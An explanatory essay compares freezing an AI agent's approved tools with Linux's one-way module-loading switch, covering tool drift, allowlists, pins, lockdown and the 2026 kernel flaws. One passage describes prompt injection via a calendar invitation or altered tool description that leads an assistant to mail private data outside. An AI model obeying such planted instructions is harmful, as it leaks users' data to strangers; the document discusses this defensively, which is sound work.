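# Locking an AI system's tools after approval: the comparison with disabling module loading in Linux

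## What can be added to a running system, and what a freeze forbids

The Linux operating system can load new parts while it runs. An administrator who distrusts this can let the machine load the parts it needs as it starts and then block all further loading until the next restart. People who deploy AI systems face a similar choice. An AI assistant often gains abilities after release through tools, which are functions outside the model that it can call, such as sending an email or running a command. Whoever runs the assistant can let its set of tools grow, or can freeze the set once someone has approved it. A freeze is a rule that nobody may add to the permitted set or change it after a given moment, until a defined reset or a new approval. How well the Linux precaution carries over to AI depends on what can still change in each kind of system after the freeze, which differs quite a lot between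 the two.

### Kernels, modules and the start of a Linux machine

The kernel is the core program of an operating system. It divides the processor and memory among the other programs and handles their access to hardware, such as when a word processor saves a file to disk. To work with a particular kind of disk, network card or printer, the kernel needs a piece of code called a driver. Any one machine contains only a small fraction of the devices that Linux supports, so distributors ship many drivers separately as modules, which are pieces of code that an administrator or the system itself can add to a running kernel. According to *ModuleJail*, the documentation of a utility that blocks unused modules, a typical Linux machine comes with several thousand modules and uses a few hundred. OSSO's *linux / local root exploit / module vetting* reports fewer than 600 different modules in use across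 a fleet of servers, with each machine using at most a tenth of those available.

Modules are convenient because they don't require a restart, but they also carry a risk. Red Hat's *Managing kernel modules* says that modern systems load modules automatically when something needs them, and that module code runs in kernel space without restriction. So nobody decides on each module, and a faulty or hostile one has the same power over the machine as the kernel itself.

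The alternative is to compile every function into the kernel beforehand. Pomerantz, Salzman and colleagues, in *The Linux Kernel Module Programming Guide*, call this the monolithic approach and list its drawbacks, which are that the kernel grows larger and each new function requires rebuilding it and restarting the machine. More broadly, "monolithic" means that the whole operating system runs in kernel space. Linux is monolithic in that sense even though modules can extend it, as SUSE's *Managing kernel modules* notes. The comparison with AI tools uses the narrow sense, a kernel that already contains everything it will ever run. A machine that loads its modules and then refuses any more comes close to this without a rebuild. It is debatable whether fixed code is safer. May (2026), in *CVE-2026-31431*, a mailing-list message about a kernel flaw, defends modules because an administrator can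 unload and disable a bad one, which is harder when the same code is part of the kernel.

Linux modules are files on a disk, but reading that disk at start-up may itself require a module. Linux therefore loads the first modules from the initramfs, a small temporary file system in memory. Landley (2005), in *Ramfs, rootfs and initramfs*, explains that the kernel unpacks this file system from a compressed archive at boot, looks there for a program named "init", and runs it as the machine's first process. That program finds the real root file system, which holds the installed system, and hands control over to it. Landley explains that a separate program does this because finding the root can be complicated, such as when it spans several disks, sits on a network server or is encrypted.

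The end of boot is therefore a natural time for a freeze. Until the real system is up, the machine must be able to add modules or it may not start, but a server with fixed hardware may need none afterwards. Cook, in *modules*, introduced the kernel setting for this as a "one-way method to block module loading". Once turned on, it stays in force until the next restart. Someone who can tamper with the initramfs could load a module before the setting is turned on, but could generally replace the kernel as well.

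### How an AI agent gets its tools

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. Granados (2026), writing for the Agentic AI Foundation, gives the example of a user who gets suggestions from the model to open the calendar and send the email, then does both by hand. An agent is a model whose output can trigger such actions directly. An application called the host makes this possible by running the model, connecting it to tool servers and controlling which tool calls go through.

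Suppose an office deploys an assistant to arrange meetings, and the head of IT approves two tools for it, one that reads staff calendars and one that sends email. An employee asks the assistant to find a free hour on Thursday and write to a client. The host passes this request to the model with the two tool definitions. A tool definition is the name, description and input format of a tool, as shown to the model. The calendar tool's definition might give the name "read_calendar", explain that the tool returns a person's appointments, and state that it needs a name and a date. The model then produces the name of a tool and its input values. The host checks the call, sends it to the tool, and adds the result to the text the model is working from. Once the model has found a free hour, it writes the message and calls the email tool in the same way.

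Few hosts contain all their tools. Many get others through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024 and which is now the common standard by which AI applications find and call tools on separate servers. By July 2026, when Model Context Protocol (2026) announced the current version, developers were downloading the protocol's main software kits nearly half a billion times a month. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes the host responsible for security policy and for getting the user's consent. Servers work independently of the host and may run on the same computer or at another company.

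To learn which tools a server offers, the host sends it a "tools/list" request and gets the definitions back. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) allows the list to change over time and to depend on the credentials sent with the request. If the assistant's account gains permission to edit calendars, for example, an editing tool may appear in the next list. Servers can notify subscribed hosts of such changes, but the specification only recommends this, and a server need not support notices at all. Each list also comes with a period during which the host may reuse its stored copy, which is five minutes in the specification's example.

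Hosts differ in how soon they act on a change. A user of Cursor's command-line coding agent complained in a forum post, *MCP*, that the program ignored change notices and picked up new tools only after a session restart. Linux with module loading disabled similarly accepts no new modules until a reboot, but at a restart Cursor's agent accepts whatever tools the server offers, without anyone approving them.

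### Five routes to an unauthorised extension

An unauthorised extension is any increase in a deployed system's capabilities that the responsible person or body did not approve. For the office assistant, that person is the head of IT, and an unauthorised extension can happen in five ways.

Adding a new tool is the nearest counterpart to loading a module. If the company that runs the calendar server adds "delete_event", the host fetches the updated list, and the assistant can then cancel meetings.

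The definition of an approved tool may change. For example, the email tool might keep its name but gain an input field for attachments, which lets the assistant send out files. Or its description might gain an instruction to copy every message to an outside address, which the model might follow because it takes directions from text that includes the description. A change in a tool's definition, address or behaviour after approval is called drift.

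A tool can also drift when the code behind it changes but its definition does not. The supplier can keep the name, description and input format the same while rewriting the program on its server so that "read_calendar" returns the whole company's appointments, or so that the email tool keeps a copy of each message. MCP lets a server label a tool, for example as read-only, but a March blog post about these labels warns that a server can apply that label and delete the user's files anyway (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Hosts must treat the labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The comparison with Linux is weaker here. Loading a module copies its code into the kernel's memory, so a freeze on modules also fixes their code, which a host cannot do for remote tools by locking its list of definitions.

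A fourth kind of gain needs no change to any tool. It comes from general-purpose tools, such as a command shell (a program that runs typed commands) or a web browser, which let an agent carry out many different actions. Suppose the head of IT had also approved a shell, so that the assistant could turn a calendar into a PDF before mailing it. A week later an employee asks how many people work in the Leeds office, and the assistant uses the shell to query the payroll database. The permission covers this, since whoever approves a shell approves everything it can do. But the head of IT approved it with PDFs in mind, and relative to that understanding the assistant has gained a great deal. Even email can do more than pass messages between people, because some booking and ticketing systems act on the messages they receive. Similarly, a Linux kernel closed to modules will still run new programs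 that a user installs.

Finally, someone may replace the model or change its instructions. The supplier might move the assistant to a stronger model that can negotiate dates with six outside firms, a task in which the old model lost track. Or an office manager might delete the instruction that a human must read each draft, so the assistant starts sending mail unsupervised. In both cases the assistant has the same two tools as before. In Linux terms this is a change of kernel, which a lock on modules does not prevent.

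Some attacks on agents use none of these routes. The same blog post discusses what the programmer Simon Willison named the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a means of communicating with the outside. The office assistant has all three on the day it is approved, because it can read private calendars, outsiders can write text in invitations, and it can send email outside the office. Instructions hidden in an invitation might get the assistant to email someone's calendar to a stranger. Researchers have demonstrated a similar attack with a malicious Google Calendar event, an MCP calendar server and a tool that runs code. A freeze would not prevent the attack on the office assistant, because the weakness is in what the head of IT approved and nothing has been added since.

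Yet the trifecta is also an argument for freezing. Model Context Protocol points out that a tool's risk depends on which other tools are present, and that users routinely combine tools from several servers in one session. Someone who reviews tools one at a time can miss a dangerous combination. If the head of IT reviews the whole set before freezing it, someone has at least looked at the combination that runs.

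### What each control permits the day after approval

A freeze, an allowlist, a pin and a signature all restrict a system to something that someone approved, but they differ in what they allow afterwards. People often speak of a freeze as if it were the same as the other three.

A freeze blocks everything new, including items the approver would not have objected to. For example, a harmless driver that was not loaded before the freeze cannot be loaded afterward.

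An allowlist specifies which items a system may load or call later, and the system refuses all others. A listed module can therefore load for the first time after approval. In a message quoted by Buczek (2026) in *Recent Kernel exploits, attack surface reduction, example IPSEC*, Bernhard Link recommends allowlists for machines whose needs the administrator knows beforehand. Link contrasts them with loading everything and then disabling module loading, which requires a restart whenever the needs change. However, a listed module that is not in use remains available, along with any flaw in it. A list of names alone also does not identify versions, so an altered item is accepted under its old name.

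A pin records the exact version or hash that someone approved, and the system rejects later versions that don't match it. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file or text, and almost any change to the original produces a different one. A pin on the email tool doesn't block a newly offered tool unless the host also refuses everything that lacks a pin. A hash of a tool's definition also doesn't detect changes to the code on the server.

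A signature shows who vouched for an item but not when, so relying on signatures lets the keyholder keep approving new items. *Kernel module signing facility*, in the Linux kernel documentation, describes a strict setting under which the kernel loads only modules with a valid signature from a key it holds. A module that the key's owner writes and signs a month after the system is approved still passes this check. The set of keys can also grow, since the kernel accepts a new key if one it already trusts has signed it. Under the permissive setting, the kernel also loads unsigned modules and merely marks itself as "tainted".

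The table below shows the differences for the office assistant, with the shell included, assuming that each control covers only tool definitions.

| Event on the next day | Freeze | Allowlist of names | Pin | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The calendar server offers "delete_event" | Refused | Refused | Refused only if the host bars unpinned tools | Accepted if signed |
| The email tool's description changes | Refused | Accepted | Refused | Accepted if signed |
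| The supplier rewrites the code behind the email tool | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| The assistant puts the shell to a new use | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| The supplier installs a stronger model | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |

A host can combine these controls, for instance by pinning every entry on an allowlist and then freezing the list. It can also extend them to more components. If the office runs the email server itself and freezes that program too, the supplier can no longer rewrite the code unnoticed. An office that controls which model it uses can freeze the model too. The new use of the shell is harder to deal with, because everything it depends on was already there when the head of IT approved the system.

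How strict a freeze is in practice also depends on re-approval, the fresh review that lets a new or changed item into a frozen set. On Linux, adding a module after the freeze requires a restart, which administrators are reluctant to do on a busy server. In an AI product, re-approval may take only a click by an administrator, and if the administrator routinely clicks without reading, the freeze does little more than delay changes.

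Two questions therefore apply to every case, whether a server or an AI system: which of the five routes did the freeze close, and which legitimate changes did it delay or prevent? The second matters because a freeze blocks repairs as well as attacks. If the head of IT freezes the tools on Monday and the supplier corrects a wrong time zone in a tool's description on Tuesday, the assistant will keep booking meetings at the wrong hour until someone re-approves the tool.

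## The Linux switch that disables module loading until reboot

The Linux setting `kernel.modules_disabled` stops the kernel from loading more modules and cannot be turned off again until the machine reboots. It is 0 when the machine starts, and an administrator or a boot script turns it on by writing a 1. Kees Cook, a Linux developer, wrote it in April 2009 to restore a protection that Linux had lost the year before.

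### What the switch replaced

Linux divides the powers of root, the administrator account, into separate permissions called capabilities, one of which allows loading and unloading modules. Older kernels kept a single list for the whole machine, the capability bounding set, which limited the capabilities a program could gain when it started. According to Linux man-pages' *capabilities(7)*, root could remove entries from this list, but only init, the machine's first process, could add any. Removing the module entry therefore stopped module loading across the machine.

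Strandboge (2007), in *About Ubuntu security*, recommended disabling module loading to users of the Linux distribution Ubuntu to keep buggy drivers out. Users had to remove the module entry last, because removing it also took away their access to the list. Ubuntu's *Kernel protections* describes the same step as a layer of defence against kernel rootkits, malicious programs that run inside the kernel and can hide an intruder's files and processes.

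Linux 2.6.25 then replaced the shared bounding set with a separate one for each thread. An administrator could still take the module capability away from a program and everything it started, but no longer from the whole machine.

Cook's patch restored the machine-wide ban with 28 new lines, including documentation. It added a variable that starts at 0 and extended two existing checks. The kernel already refused to load or unload modules for a process without the module capability, and it now refuses to do so for any process when the variable is 1. The patch accepts only 1 as a new value, so writing to the variable cannot turn the switch off again. The old list was weaker in this respect because someone could always get init to put the module entry back, as Cook (2009) notes in *blocking module loading*.

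That post, from July 2009, includes a terminal session on a pre-release of Linux 2.6.31, the version that introduced the switch. Working as root, Cook first reads the setting, which is 0, and loads `usb-storage`, the driver for USB disks, which then appears in the list of loaded modules. Cook then writes a 1 to the setting and tries to unload the driver, which fails with the message "Operation not permitted". An attempt to load a compression module, `zlib_deflate`, fails in the same way. Finally, Cook tries to write a 0 and gets a different error, "Invalid argument", and the setting still reads 1. This error fits the code, in which the kernel rejects 0 as a value that the setting cannot take, whatever the user's privileges.

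The switch blocks both loading and unloading modules, so the USB driver stays in memory until the reboot, as does any module loaded by mistake beforehand.

Cook (2017) explained in a mailing-list discussion that settings even root cannot reverse should be applied at boot, so that an attacker who later gains root privileges cannot undo them. This only makes sense if the attacker cannot bypass the setting. In that discussion, the developer Solar Designer saw no good reason to make a newly proposed setting one-way, because it would have blocked only automatic loading, and a privileged process could still have loaded modules explicitly. The objection doesn't apply to `modules_disabled`, which blocks both explicit and automatic loading, as Cook confirmed later the same day.

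### When to set it

The switch freezes the set of loaded modules, so its timing matters. A script in the initramfs can load a fixed list of modules and set the switch to 1 before handing over to the installed system. Little other software has run by then, so an unwanted module has little opportunity to load. But whoever writes the list must anticipate every module the machine will need later, such as those for its network card, its backup disk's file system and its firewall.

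Disabling module loading from a script at the end of boot is easier. By then the kernel has detected the hardware and loaded modules on demand as services started, so the set of loaded modules is close to what the machine uses. But every program that starts during boot does so while module loading is still allowed. If an intruder has replaced one of those programs, it can load a module before the script disables loading.

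Module loading may be disabled earlier than an administrator intended. Linux distributions usually keep a file of kernel settings, and an administrator can turn on the switch there. But some distributions read that file at about the same time as the list of modules, and if the settings are applied first, the kernel locks before it has all its modules, as Cook (2012) explains in *clean module disabling*. Cook had been setting the switch in the last boot script on his own servers. The post proposes a tidier method, which uses a pseudo-module named "disable". An administrator lists the modules that the machine needs and puts "disable" on the final line. The program that loads the modules works through the list in order, so it sets the switch only after it has handled the others.

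A user reports in *Failing systemd unit files using kernel.modules_disabled=1*, a thread on the forum of the Linux distribution Whonix, that setting the switch too early kept 40 modules from loading on a virtual machine. Listing the modules in the standard directory did not help. A separate service solved the problem by loading each one before the system applied its kernel settings. Some machines fail to boot if the switch is set too early.

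Young, in *module*, added a start-up parameter that sets the switch before any module can load, for developers who want to test a changed kernel. The initramfs can't load modules either, so the kernel must already contain every driver the machine needs to start.

Most administrators never took on all this work. When another developer proposed in 2010 to replace `modules_disabled` with a differently named setting, Cook (2010) supported the idea and expected little trouble because "the audience is so small".

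### Is a locked kernel as secure as a monolithic one?

Cook meant the switch to let cautious server administrators avoid building a monolithic kernel. The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Self-Protection* mentions both options as ways to disable module loading entirely, so that root cannot put arbitrary code into the kernel "via the module loader interface". People sometimes go further and treat the switch and a monolithic kernel as about equally secure.

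Suppose one server starts, loads forty modules and then disables module loading. A second server runs a kernel with the same forty drivers compiled in and no support for modules. The two kernels now contain much the same code, and neither accepts more through the module loader. They are equally secure, and either can keep unapproved code out, only if nobody has tampered with the files from which the machine starts, the forty modules are all the server needs, and there is no other way to get code into the kernel.

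One weakness of the switch is that it relies on the boot files, which root can usually rewrite. Grubb (2011), then at Red Hat, pointed out that an intruder with root access can set the machine to load a hostile module at the next start, from the initramfs if necessary, and then reboot it. The reboot resets the switch to 0, so it doesn't block the module. A monolithic kernel is hardly safer, since such an intruder can usually replace the kernel file on disk. Both attacks require a reboot, which Grubb says might get attention. That gives some protection on a server that normally runs for months.

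Unlike the server whose kernel was built without module support, the locked server needs a script to disable module loading each time it starts. If someone deletes that line from the script, or an update removes it, the machine boots normally and accepts modules, possibly without anyone noticing.

Grubb reported a proposal that would have made the boot files trustworthy. The kernel and the initramfs would sit on read-only media, and the initramfs would contain every module that the machine would ever load. The module files in the installed system would then be unused, so an intruder's changes to them would have no effect. Before handing over to the installed system, the initramfs would also remove the module capability from the helper programs that the kernel calls to load modules. Grubb added that there were "lots of loose ends".

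A set of modules that is complete when the server is locked may not stay complete. If a technician plugs in a new type of network card, the locked server can't use it until someone adds the driver to the list and reboots. The monolithic server needs a rebuilt kernel and a reboot for the same card, so the switch takes less work here and is no less secure. However, the easy way to avoid missing a driver is to load every module that might be useful before locking, and each of those modules then stays in the kernel with whatever flaws it has. Someone who compiles a kernel by hand can make the same mistake, but has to choose each driver deliberately.

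The remaining assumption, that the module loader is the only way into the kernel, is false for both servers. *Protecting Commodity Kernels from Execution of Unauthorized Code* (Wurster, van Oorschot and Jaeger, 2011) surveys the routes by which ordinary programs can alter a running kernel. Loading a module is the easiest. Others go through direct access to memory, memory contents that the system has moved to disk, hardware that can write to memory, adjustable kernel parameters, and the boot process. Linux included most of these by design, for debugging or for communicating with devices. Flaws in the kernel's own code are another route.

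Ubuntu's documentation presented the switch as a protection against kernel rootkits. In *kernel: modules_disabled policy*, Vasiliy Kulikov (2011) objected that a rootkit's author who already has root access has other ways to write to kernel memory. Kulikov asked whether the switch gives "a false sense of security" and whether anyone could ever find and close all of these routes. Other kernel developers had told Kulikov that the switch did nothing to protect the kernel from root.

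Cook (2011) replied within half an hour and conceded that skilled attackers would move to the remaining routes, as they had when developers closed earlier ones. But Cook thought that "does nothing" made sense only to people who demand perfect security. Cook prefers to see security as layered, and on that view the switch does something because it stops some attacks. The 2009 post announcing the switch already included the line "It's not a cure-all, but it's another layer."

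Cook is right on the narrow question, since an attack that depends on loading a module does fail. But Kulikov is right that an administrator shouldn't conclude from this that root cannot change the kernel. Someone who believes that may leave out other measures that are needed. The objection applies equally to a monolithic kernel, which has the same memory interfaces and hardware, so it lowers the value of both servers' protection without changing how the two compare.

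Kulikov's argument has much less force when the attacker is an ordinary user without root privileges. Such a user can't use most of these routes, but can often cause the kernel to load a module automatically, for example by requesting a rarely used network protocol. The module is a genuine one from the distributor, but if it contains a flaw, the user may be able to exploit it to become root. *Kernel Self-Protection* warns about this unexpected growth in the code that an attacker can reach. The switch completely prevents it for modules not already loaded when it is set, and root's other ways into the kernel don't matter here because the attacker isn't root yet. Cook, too, ranked protecting the kernel from non-root users above protecting it from root.

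Developers disagreed about whether `modules_disabled` should also block other ways of modifying the kernel's memory. A 2011 patch would have made it turn off hibernation, which saves that memory to disk, where root might alter it. Machek (2011) accepted that this was possible but objected to using a setting of that name for everything that can modify kernel memory. Another Linux function, kexec, lets a running kernel start a different one without going through the machine's firmware. Cook (2014), in *kexec*, added a separate one-way setting that blocks the loading of such replacement kernels, because without it root could still modify kernel memory too easily on a machine with `modules_disabled` set. As with modules, an administrator may load a replacement kernel early, for use after a crash, and then lock that choice. Cook intended the setting for machines on which perfect enforcement is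 hard, and hoped it would at least allow more time to discover an attack. According to the current description of `modules_disabled`, reproduced in Sysctl Explorer's *modules_disabled*, people generally use the two switches together.

### Lockdown, signed modules and LoadPin

The most systematic answer to Kulikov's question came eight years later, when Torvalds (2019), in *Kernel lockdown patches for v5.4*, accepted a feature called lockdown into Linux. Lockdown is an attempt to list every intentional way in which programs outside the kernel can read or change kernel memory, and to disable them together. It covers only these intentional routes, "interfaces not flaws" as Cook (2020) puts it in *security things in Linux v5.4*, so an attacker can still get in through a bug in the kernel.

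Lockdown has two modes. Integrity mode stops root from modifying the kernel. Confidentiality mode also stops root from reading kernel memory that might contain secrets, such as cryptographic keys. On the blog *mjg59*, the developer Matthew Garrett (2020) recommends only integrity mode for general-purpose distributions. Linux has no good way of marking which parts of kernel memory hold secrets, so confidentiality mode blocks access to all of it, which also blocks many legitimate tools for tracing faults. Integrity mode also disables functions that people use. One reader of Garrett's post wanted lockdown but could not use it because the laptop would no longer hibernate.

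Garrett's main reason for lockdown concerns the boot files. Many computers now have Secure Boot, in which the firmware starts only software with a signature it accepts. This guarantees that the kernel is genuine when it starts. The guarantee is worth much less if root can change the kernel a minute later and set up a program that repeats the change after every boot. Lockdown therefore turns on automatically on many machines that start under Secure Boot, according to the Linux man-pages' *kernel_lockdown(7)*.

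Lockdown closes the routes for changing the running kernel that `modules_disabled` leaves open, but it still lets modules load if they have valid signatures. An administrator who wants a fixed kernel can use both, because `modules_disabled` keeps the kernel fixed only if those other routes are closed.

Signatures also help with tampered boot files. If the kernel requires them, an intruder gains nothing by adding an unsigned module to the initramfs, because the kernel checks the signature at loading, wherever the file came from. However, the check doesn't cover the script that is supposed to set `modules_disabled`, and it works only if the kernel itself is genuine. Whoever holds the private key can also keep approving modules. The Linux kernel documentation warns that malware could use a private key left on the machine to sign its own modules, and advises owners to destroy the key or store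 it somewhere secure. A normal build generates a new key pair if there is none, and needs the private key only until it has signed the modules. If the builder then deletes it, and the kernel trusts no other key, nobody can sign another module for that kernel. The set of acceptable modules is then fixed from the day of the build, though any of them can still load later. This is quite close to a freeze, with far less risk of leaving out a driver that someone later needs.

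LoadPin reaches a similar result without individual signatures. It requires all files the kernel loads, both modules and device firmware, to come from the same file system. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *LoadPin*, this is the file system that the first loaded file comes from, and it should be on a read-only device, such as a CD-ROM or a disk partition whose contents the kernel checks cryptographically. Kees Cook (2016) says in *LSM*, the message that introduced the patches, that Chrome OS, Google's laptop operating system, uses LoadPin this way and so doesn't need to sign modules. InternetNews' *Linux 4.7 Gets a Security Boost with ChromeOS Feature* reported LoadPin's addition to the general kernel that year.

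LoadPin suits a laptop much better than `modules_disabled` does. The owner will eventually plug in a camera or a docking station, and the driver has to load without a reboot. LoadPin allows this because the manufacturer has approved the whole partition, including drivers that this particular laptop has never used. An ordinary user may therefore still trigger the loading of a flawed module on the partition. LoadPin also depends heavily on the storage device being read-only. If the file system is writable, the kernel offers a setting that turns the restriction off, which is useful for testing but gives up most of the protection against root.

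### An experiment with restricting kernel code

None of this shows how much security a smaller or fixed kernel adds. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2018) measured something close to it in *KASR*. Their system runs in a hypervisor, the layer of software beneath an operating system that lets several virtual machines share one computer. The hypervisor can mark any page (a 4-kilobyte block) of memory as non-executable, and the operating system cannot reverse this.

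KASR begins with a training stage, in which the researchers start a clean copy of Linux with a particular workload, such as a web server, while the hypervisor withholds permission to execute kernel code. Each time the kernel tries to run code on a page without permission, the processor hands control to the hypervisor, which records the page and whether the kernel used it during startup, normal running or shutdown, then lets the kernel continue. After about ten rounds, the hypervisor has a list of the code that this workload needs. In the enforcement stage, it makes all other kernel pages non-executable and permits only the listed pages that belong to the current phase. Code that Linux needs only for starting up can no longer run once the first user program starts.

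Zhang and colleagues tried this on Ubuntu Server with five workloads. The web server's kernel had 2,238 pages of code in memory. Removing what the workload never used left 1,043, and separating the phases left 817. The reduction was between 61% and 66% across the workloads (64% in the abstract). The average slowdown was below 1% in each of three performance tests.

A page count is a rough measure of danger, and the researchers also looked at known vulnerabilities. They found 14 from the preceding two years in kernel code that was in memory under all five workloads. KASR removed about 40% of them, well below the 64% figure for pages. Perhaps people find more flaws in the code they use because that is the code they look at, but 14 cases are too few to settle it.

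KASR also stopped all six real rootkits that the researchers tried. Each rootkit inserted a module and then redirected a kernel function to its own code. KASR did not prevent either step, but the attack failed when the kernel tried to run the new code, because the pages containing it were not on the list. `modules_disabled` should have stopped the same six earlier, when they tried to load their modules, provided that the switch was already set. The test therefore supports both methods against rootkits that load as modules, but it included none that came in by another route, which is where Kulikov expected the switch to fail.

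The switch doesn't account for the 64%. The 2,238 pages at the start of the web-server experiment are the kernel plus the modules already loaded, and a locked machine keeps all of them. Setting `modules_disabled` only prevents the number from growing, whereas KASR removes loaded code that the system isn't using.

If a server's work is steady, a short period of observation may be enough to learn what it needs. In the experiment, the first round of training for the web server found 1,038 pages, 99% of the final number, and the list stopped growing after six rounds. The researchers admit that training could miss a rare case, although they never saw one. When the kernel tries to run code outside the list, they suggest stopping the machine if security comes first, or recording the event and carrying on if availability does. Training also requires trusting that the system is clean, just as using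 `modules_disabled` requires trusting the boot files.

KASR and the switch also differ in where they keep the lock. `modules_disabled` is a variable in the protected kernel's own memory, so an intruder who can write to that memory by another route could change it. KASR keeps its list in the hypervisor, out of the kernel's reach. An AI host that holds the list of approved tools is like KASR in this respect, because the model only produces text and cannot directly access the list. This protection is lost if an approved tool can edit the host's files.

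## The Linux kernel flaws of spring 2026: a test of the freeze and its alternatives

In April and May 2026, researchers published several flaws in the Linux kernel that let anyone with an ordinary account on a machine become root. The flawed code belonged to features that few machines use, and on many machines it wasn't in memory until an attacker asked for it. `modules_disabled`, the switch that stops module loading until the next reboot, should help most in such cases. Administrators who had not set the switch had to find other defences within days.

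### How an ordinary user gets a module loaded

Only a privileged process can load a module directly, but the kernel also loads modules on its own when a program requests a feature the kernel lacks. The Linux kernel documentation's *Documentation for /proc/sys/kernel/* gives the example of a program that tries to mount a disk whose file system the kernel doesn't recognise. The kernel then runs a helper program, normally `modprobe`, which finds and inserts the right module. The helper runs as root even if the request came from an ordinary user. Nobody has chosen to load the module, and the administrator may not know it exists.

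When the first flaw became public, a member of the oss-security mailing list suggested rating it low if nothing loaded the vulnerable module by default. Justin Swartz answered that an unprivileged user could trigger the automatic loader just by requesting a certain kind of socket, a channel through which programs communicate. David Shrader reported that user action could load the module in Shrader's environment too. An attacker can therefore reach a module that is on the disk but not yet loaded.

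Automatic loading exists for good reasons. Swartz mentions drivers for devices that someone plugs in later, which the kernel doesn't need while the device is absent. But automatic loading covers much more than hardware. Hanno Böck pointed out on the same list that distributions now commonly install most or all modules and let them load automatically, so people can be vulnerable through features they never use.

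### Copy Fail and Dirty Frag

Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) is a flaw in `algif_aead`, a module that lets ordinary programs use the kernel's encryption functions, though very few do. Linuxfabrik's *Kernel Vulnerability 'Copy Fail' (CVE-2026-31431)* (2026) says that disk encryption, SSH, IPsec and standard builds of the common encryption libraries work without the module. Biggers (2026), in *[PATCH] crypto*, called the interface behind the module "almost completely unnecessary" and proposed marking it as deprecated. Biggers added that language models had sped up the discovery of vulnerabilities and that the interface took more effort to maintain than its use justified.

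A fix existed well before most people heard of the flaw. According to the timeline in Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-002 Cryptographic Subsystem Privilege Escalation* (2026), the discoverer contacted the kernel developers privately on 23 March, and they added a patch to the main version of Linux on 1 April. The discoverer published a working exploit on 29 April. Red Hat released its first corrected kernel on 4 May, so its customers faced a public exploit for five days without an official fix.

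Dirty Frag, which became public on 7 May, is a pair of flaws described in Ubuntu's *Dirty Frag Linux kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability mitigations* (2026). CVE-2026-43284 affects the modules `esp4` and `esp6`, which belong to IPsec, a system that many virtual private networks (VPNs) use to encrypt traffic. CVE-2026-43500 affects `rxrpc`, which supports the distributed file system AFS. The flaws are independent, so disabling the modules for one leaves the other open to attack. Another flaw in the IPsec code, Fragnesia, followed within a week.

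### Which machines a freeze would have protected

A freeze protects against these attacks only if the vulnerable code is not already in the kernel when the administrator sets the switch. For Copy Fail, this depended mainly on how the distributor had built the kernel. Linuxfabrik explains that Debian and Ubuntu ship `algif_aead` as a loadable module, while Red Hat Enterprise Linux and relatives such as Rocky Linux and AlmaLinux build it into the kernel. A frozen Ubuntu server that had not loaded the module would have been safe on the day the exploit appeared, but the exploit would still have worked on a frozen Red Hat server because it didn't need to load a module.

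A freeze would have protected the same Red Hat server from Dirty Frag, unless the server used IPsec. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-003 Networking subsystem Privilege Escalation* (2026) says that `esp4` and `esp6` are loadable modules there, and that the `rxrpc` flaw does not affect its products. A VPN gateway that uses IPsec has `esp4` and `esp6` in memory before any freeze, so it stays vulnerable.

The freeze's effect on Ubuntu is less certain. *Tag Archives*, a page from a security blog, reports that Ubuntu loads `rxrpc` by default. If so, freezing the kernel at the end of boot would have left the vulnerable module loaded. Freezing it in the initramfs, with a deliberately chosen list of modules, would have kept the module out. Ubuntu's advice does not settle this, but it includes a command that administrators can use to check whether any of the three modules is loaded.

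| Machine | Flaw | Vulnerable code before the attack | Would an earlier freeze have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red Hat Enterprise Linux and relatives | Copy Fail | Part of the kernel | No |
| Debian or Ubuntu, encryption module unused | Copy Fail | On disk only | Yes |
| Red Hat Enterprise Linux without IPsec | Dirty Frag | On disk only | Yes |
| Ubuntu without IPsec, `rxrpc` already loaded | Dirty Frag | Partly in memory | No, because one flaw is enough |
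| VPN gateway using IPsec | Dirty Frag | In memory | No |

These answers are inferred from where the code was. Nobody has compared break-ins on frozen and unfrozen machines. A test at OSSO gives some direct support. The administrator Walter Doekes blocked `algif_aead` and then tried the first step of the Copy Fail exploit, which failed because the kernel could not find the required module. A freeze would have stopped the attack at the same point.

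### Blocking the modules by name

The quickest response was to block the vulnerable module by name. An administrator adds a configuration line that makes `modprobe` run a failing command instead of loading the module. Ubuntu sent out this line as an automatic update on 30 April, the day after the exploit appeared (*USN-8226-1*, 2026). Doekes added the same line to all of OSSO's servers and searched an inventory of loaded modules for machines where the module was already in memory.

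Like the freeze, blocking a module does nothing when the code is built into the kernel. The University of Tartu's computing centre warned that the block fails silently on such systems, so an administrator could believe that a vulnerable machine was safe. A Rocky Linux forum user who tried to remove the module did get an error message saying that it was built in. Red Hat's customers instead had to add a start-up option that stops the kernel from initialising the flawed function, and then reboot.

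Blocking a module by name is also a response to a known flaw. Eight days after OSSO had dealt with Copy Fail, Dirty Frag required blocking three more modules, and Doekes expected further flaws as AI models examined the kernel. But a block can remain useful after the flaw that prompted it is fixed. University of Cologne's *Vulnerabilities CVE-2026-43284 ("Dirty Frag")...* (2026) advises administrators, in an update of 13 May, to keep the three modules disabled even on kernels with the Dirty Frag fix, because this also reduces the risk from Fragnesia. People who had blocked the modules a week earlier were therefore partly protected against a flaw they hadn't heard of. The same reasoning supports blocking unused modules in advance.

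This method disables IPsec, so for machines that need it, Red Hat suggested turning off unprivileged user namespaces, a feature that lets ordinary users create isolated environments. This stops both flaws that affect Red Hat and keeps IPsec running, but it may break sandboxed browsers and some containers (packaged programs that run in isolation but share the machine's kernel). A frozen VPN gateway could also have used this option, since it doesn't require loading or unloading modules.

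### Blocking everything the machine does not use

*ModuleJail* blocks thousands of modules by name. The administrator runs the script when the machine is in its normal working state. The script exempts the modules that are loaded at that point, a built-in list of essential ones and any others the administrator has listed, and blocks the rest. On a test machine with Ubuntu 24.04, it blocked 6,363 of 6,474 modules, leaving 111. It blocked about 97% of the modules on a Debian machine and 96% on a Rocky Linux machine.

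This resembles a freeze at the end of boot, but it is easier to undo. Deleting the file and rebooting removes every block. The documentation also says that root can bring back one module without a reboot by running an ordinary `modprobe` command. That is doubtful, because Linuxfabrik tests a similar block by checking that the same command fails. Root can bypass the block by adding an option that tells `modprobe` to ignore such rules.

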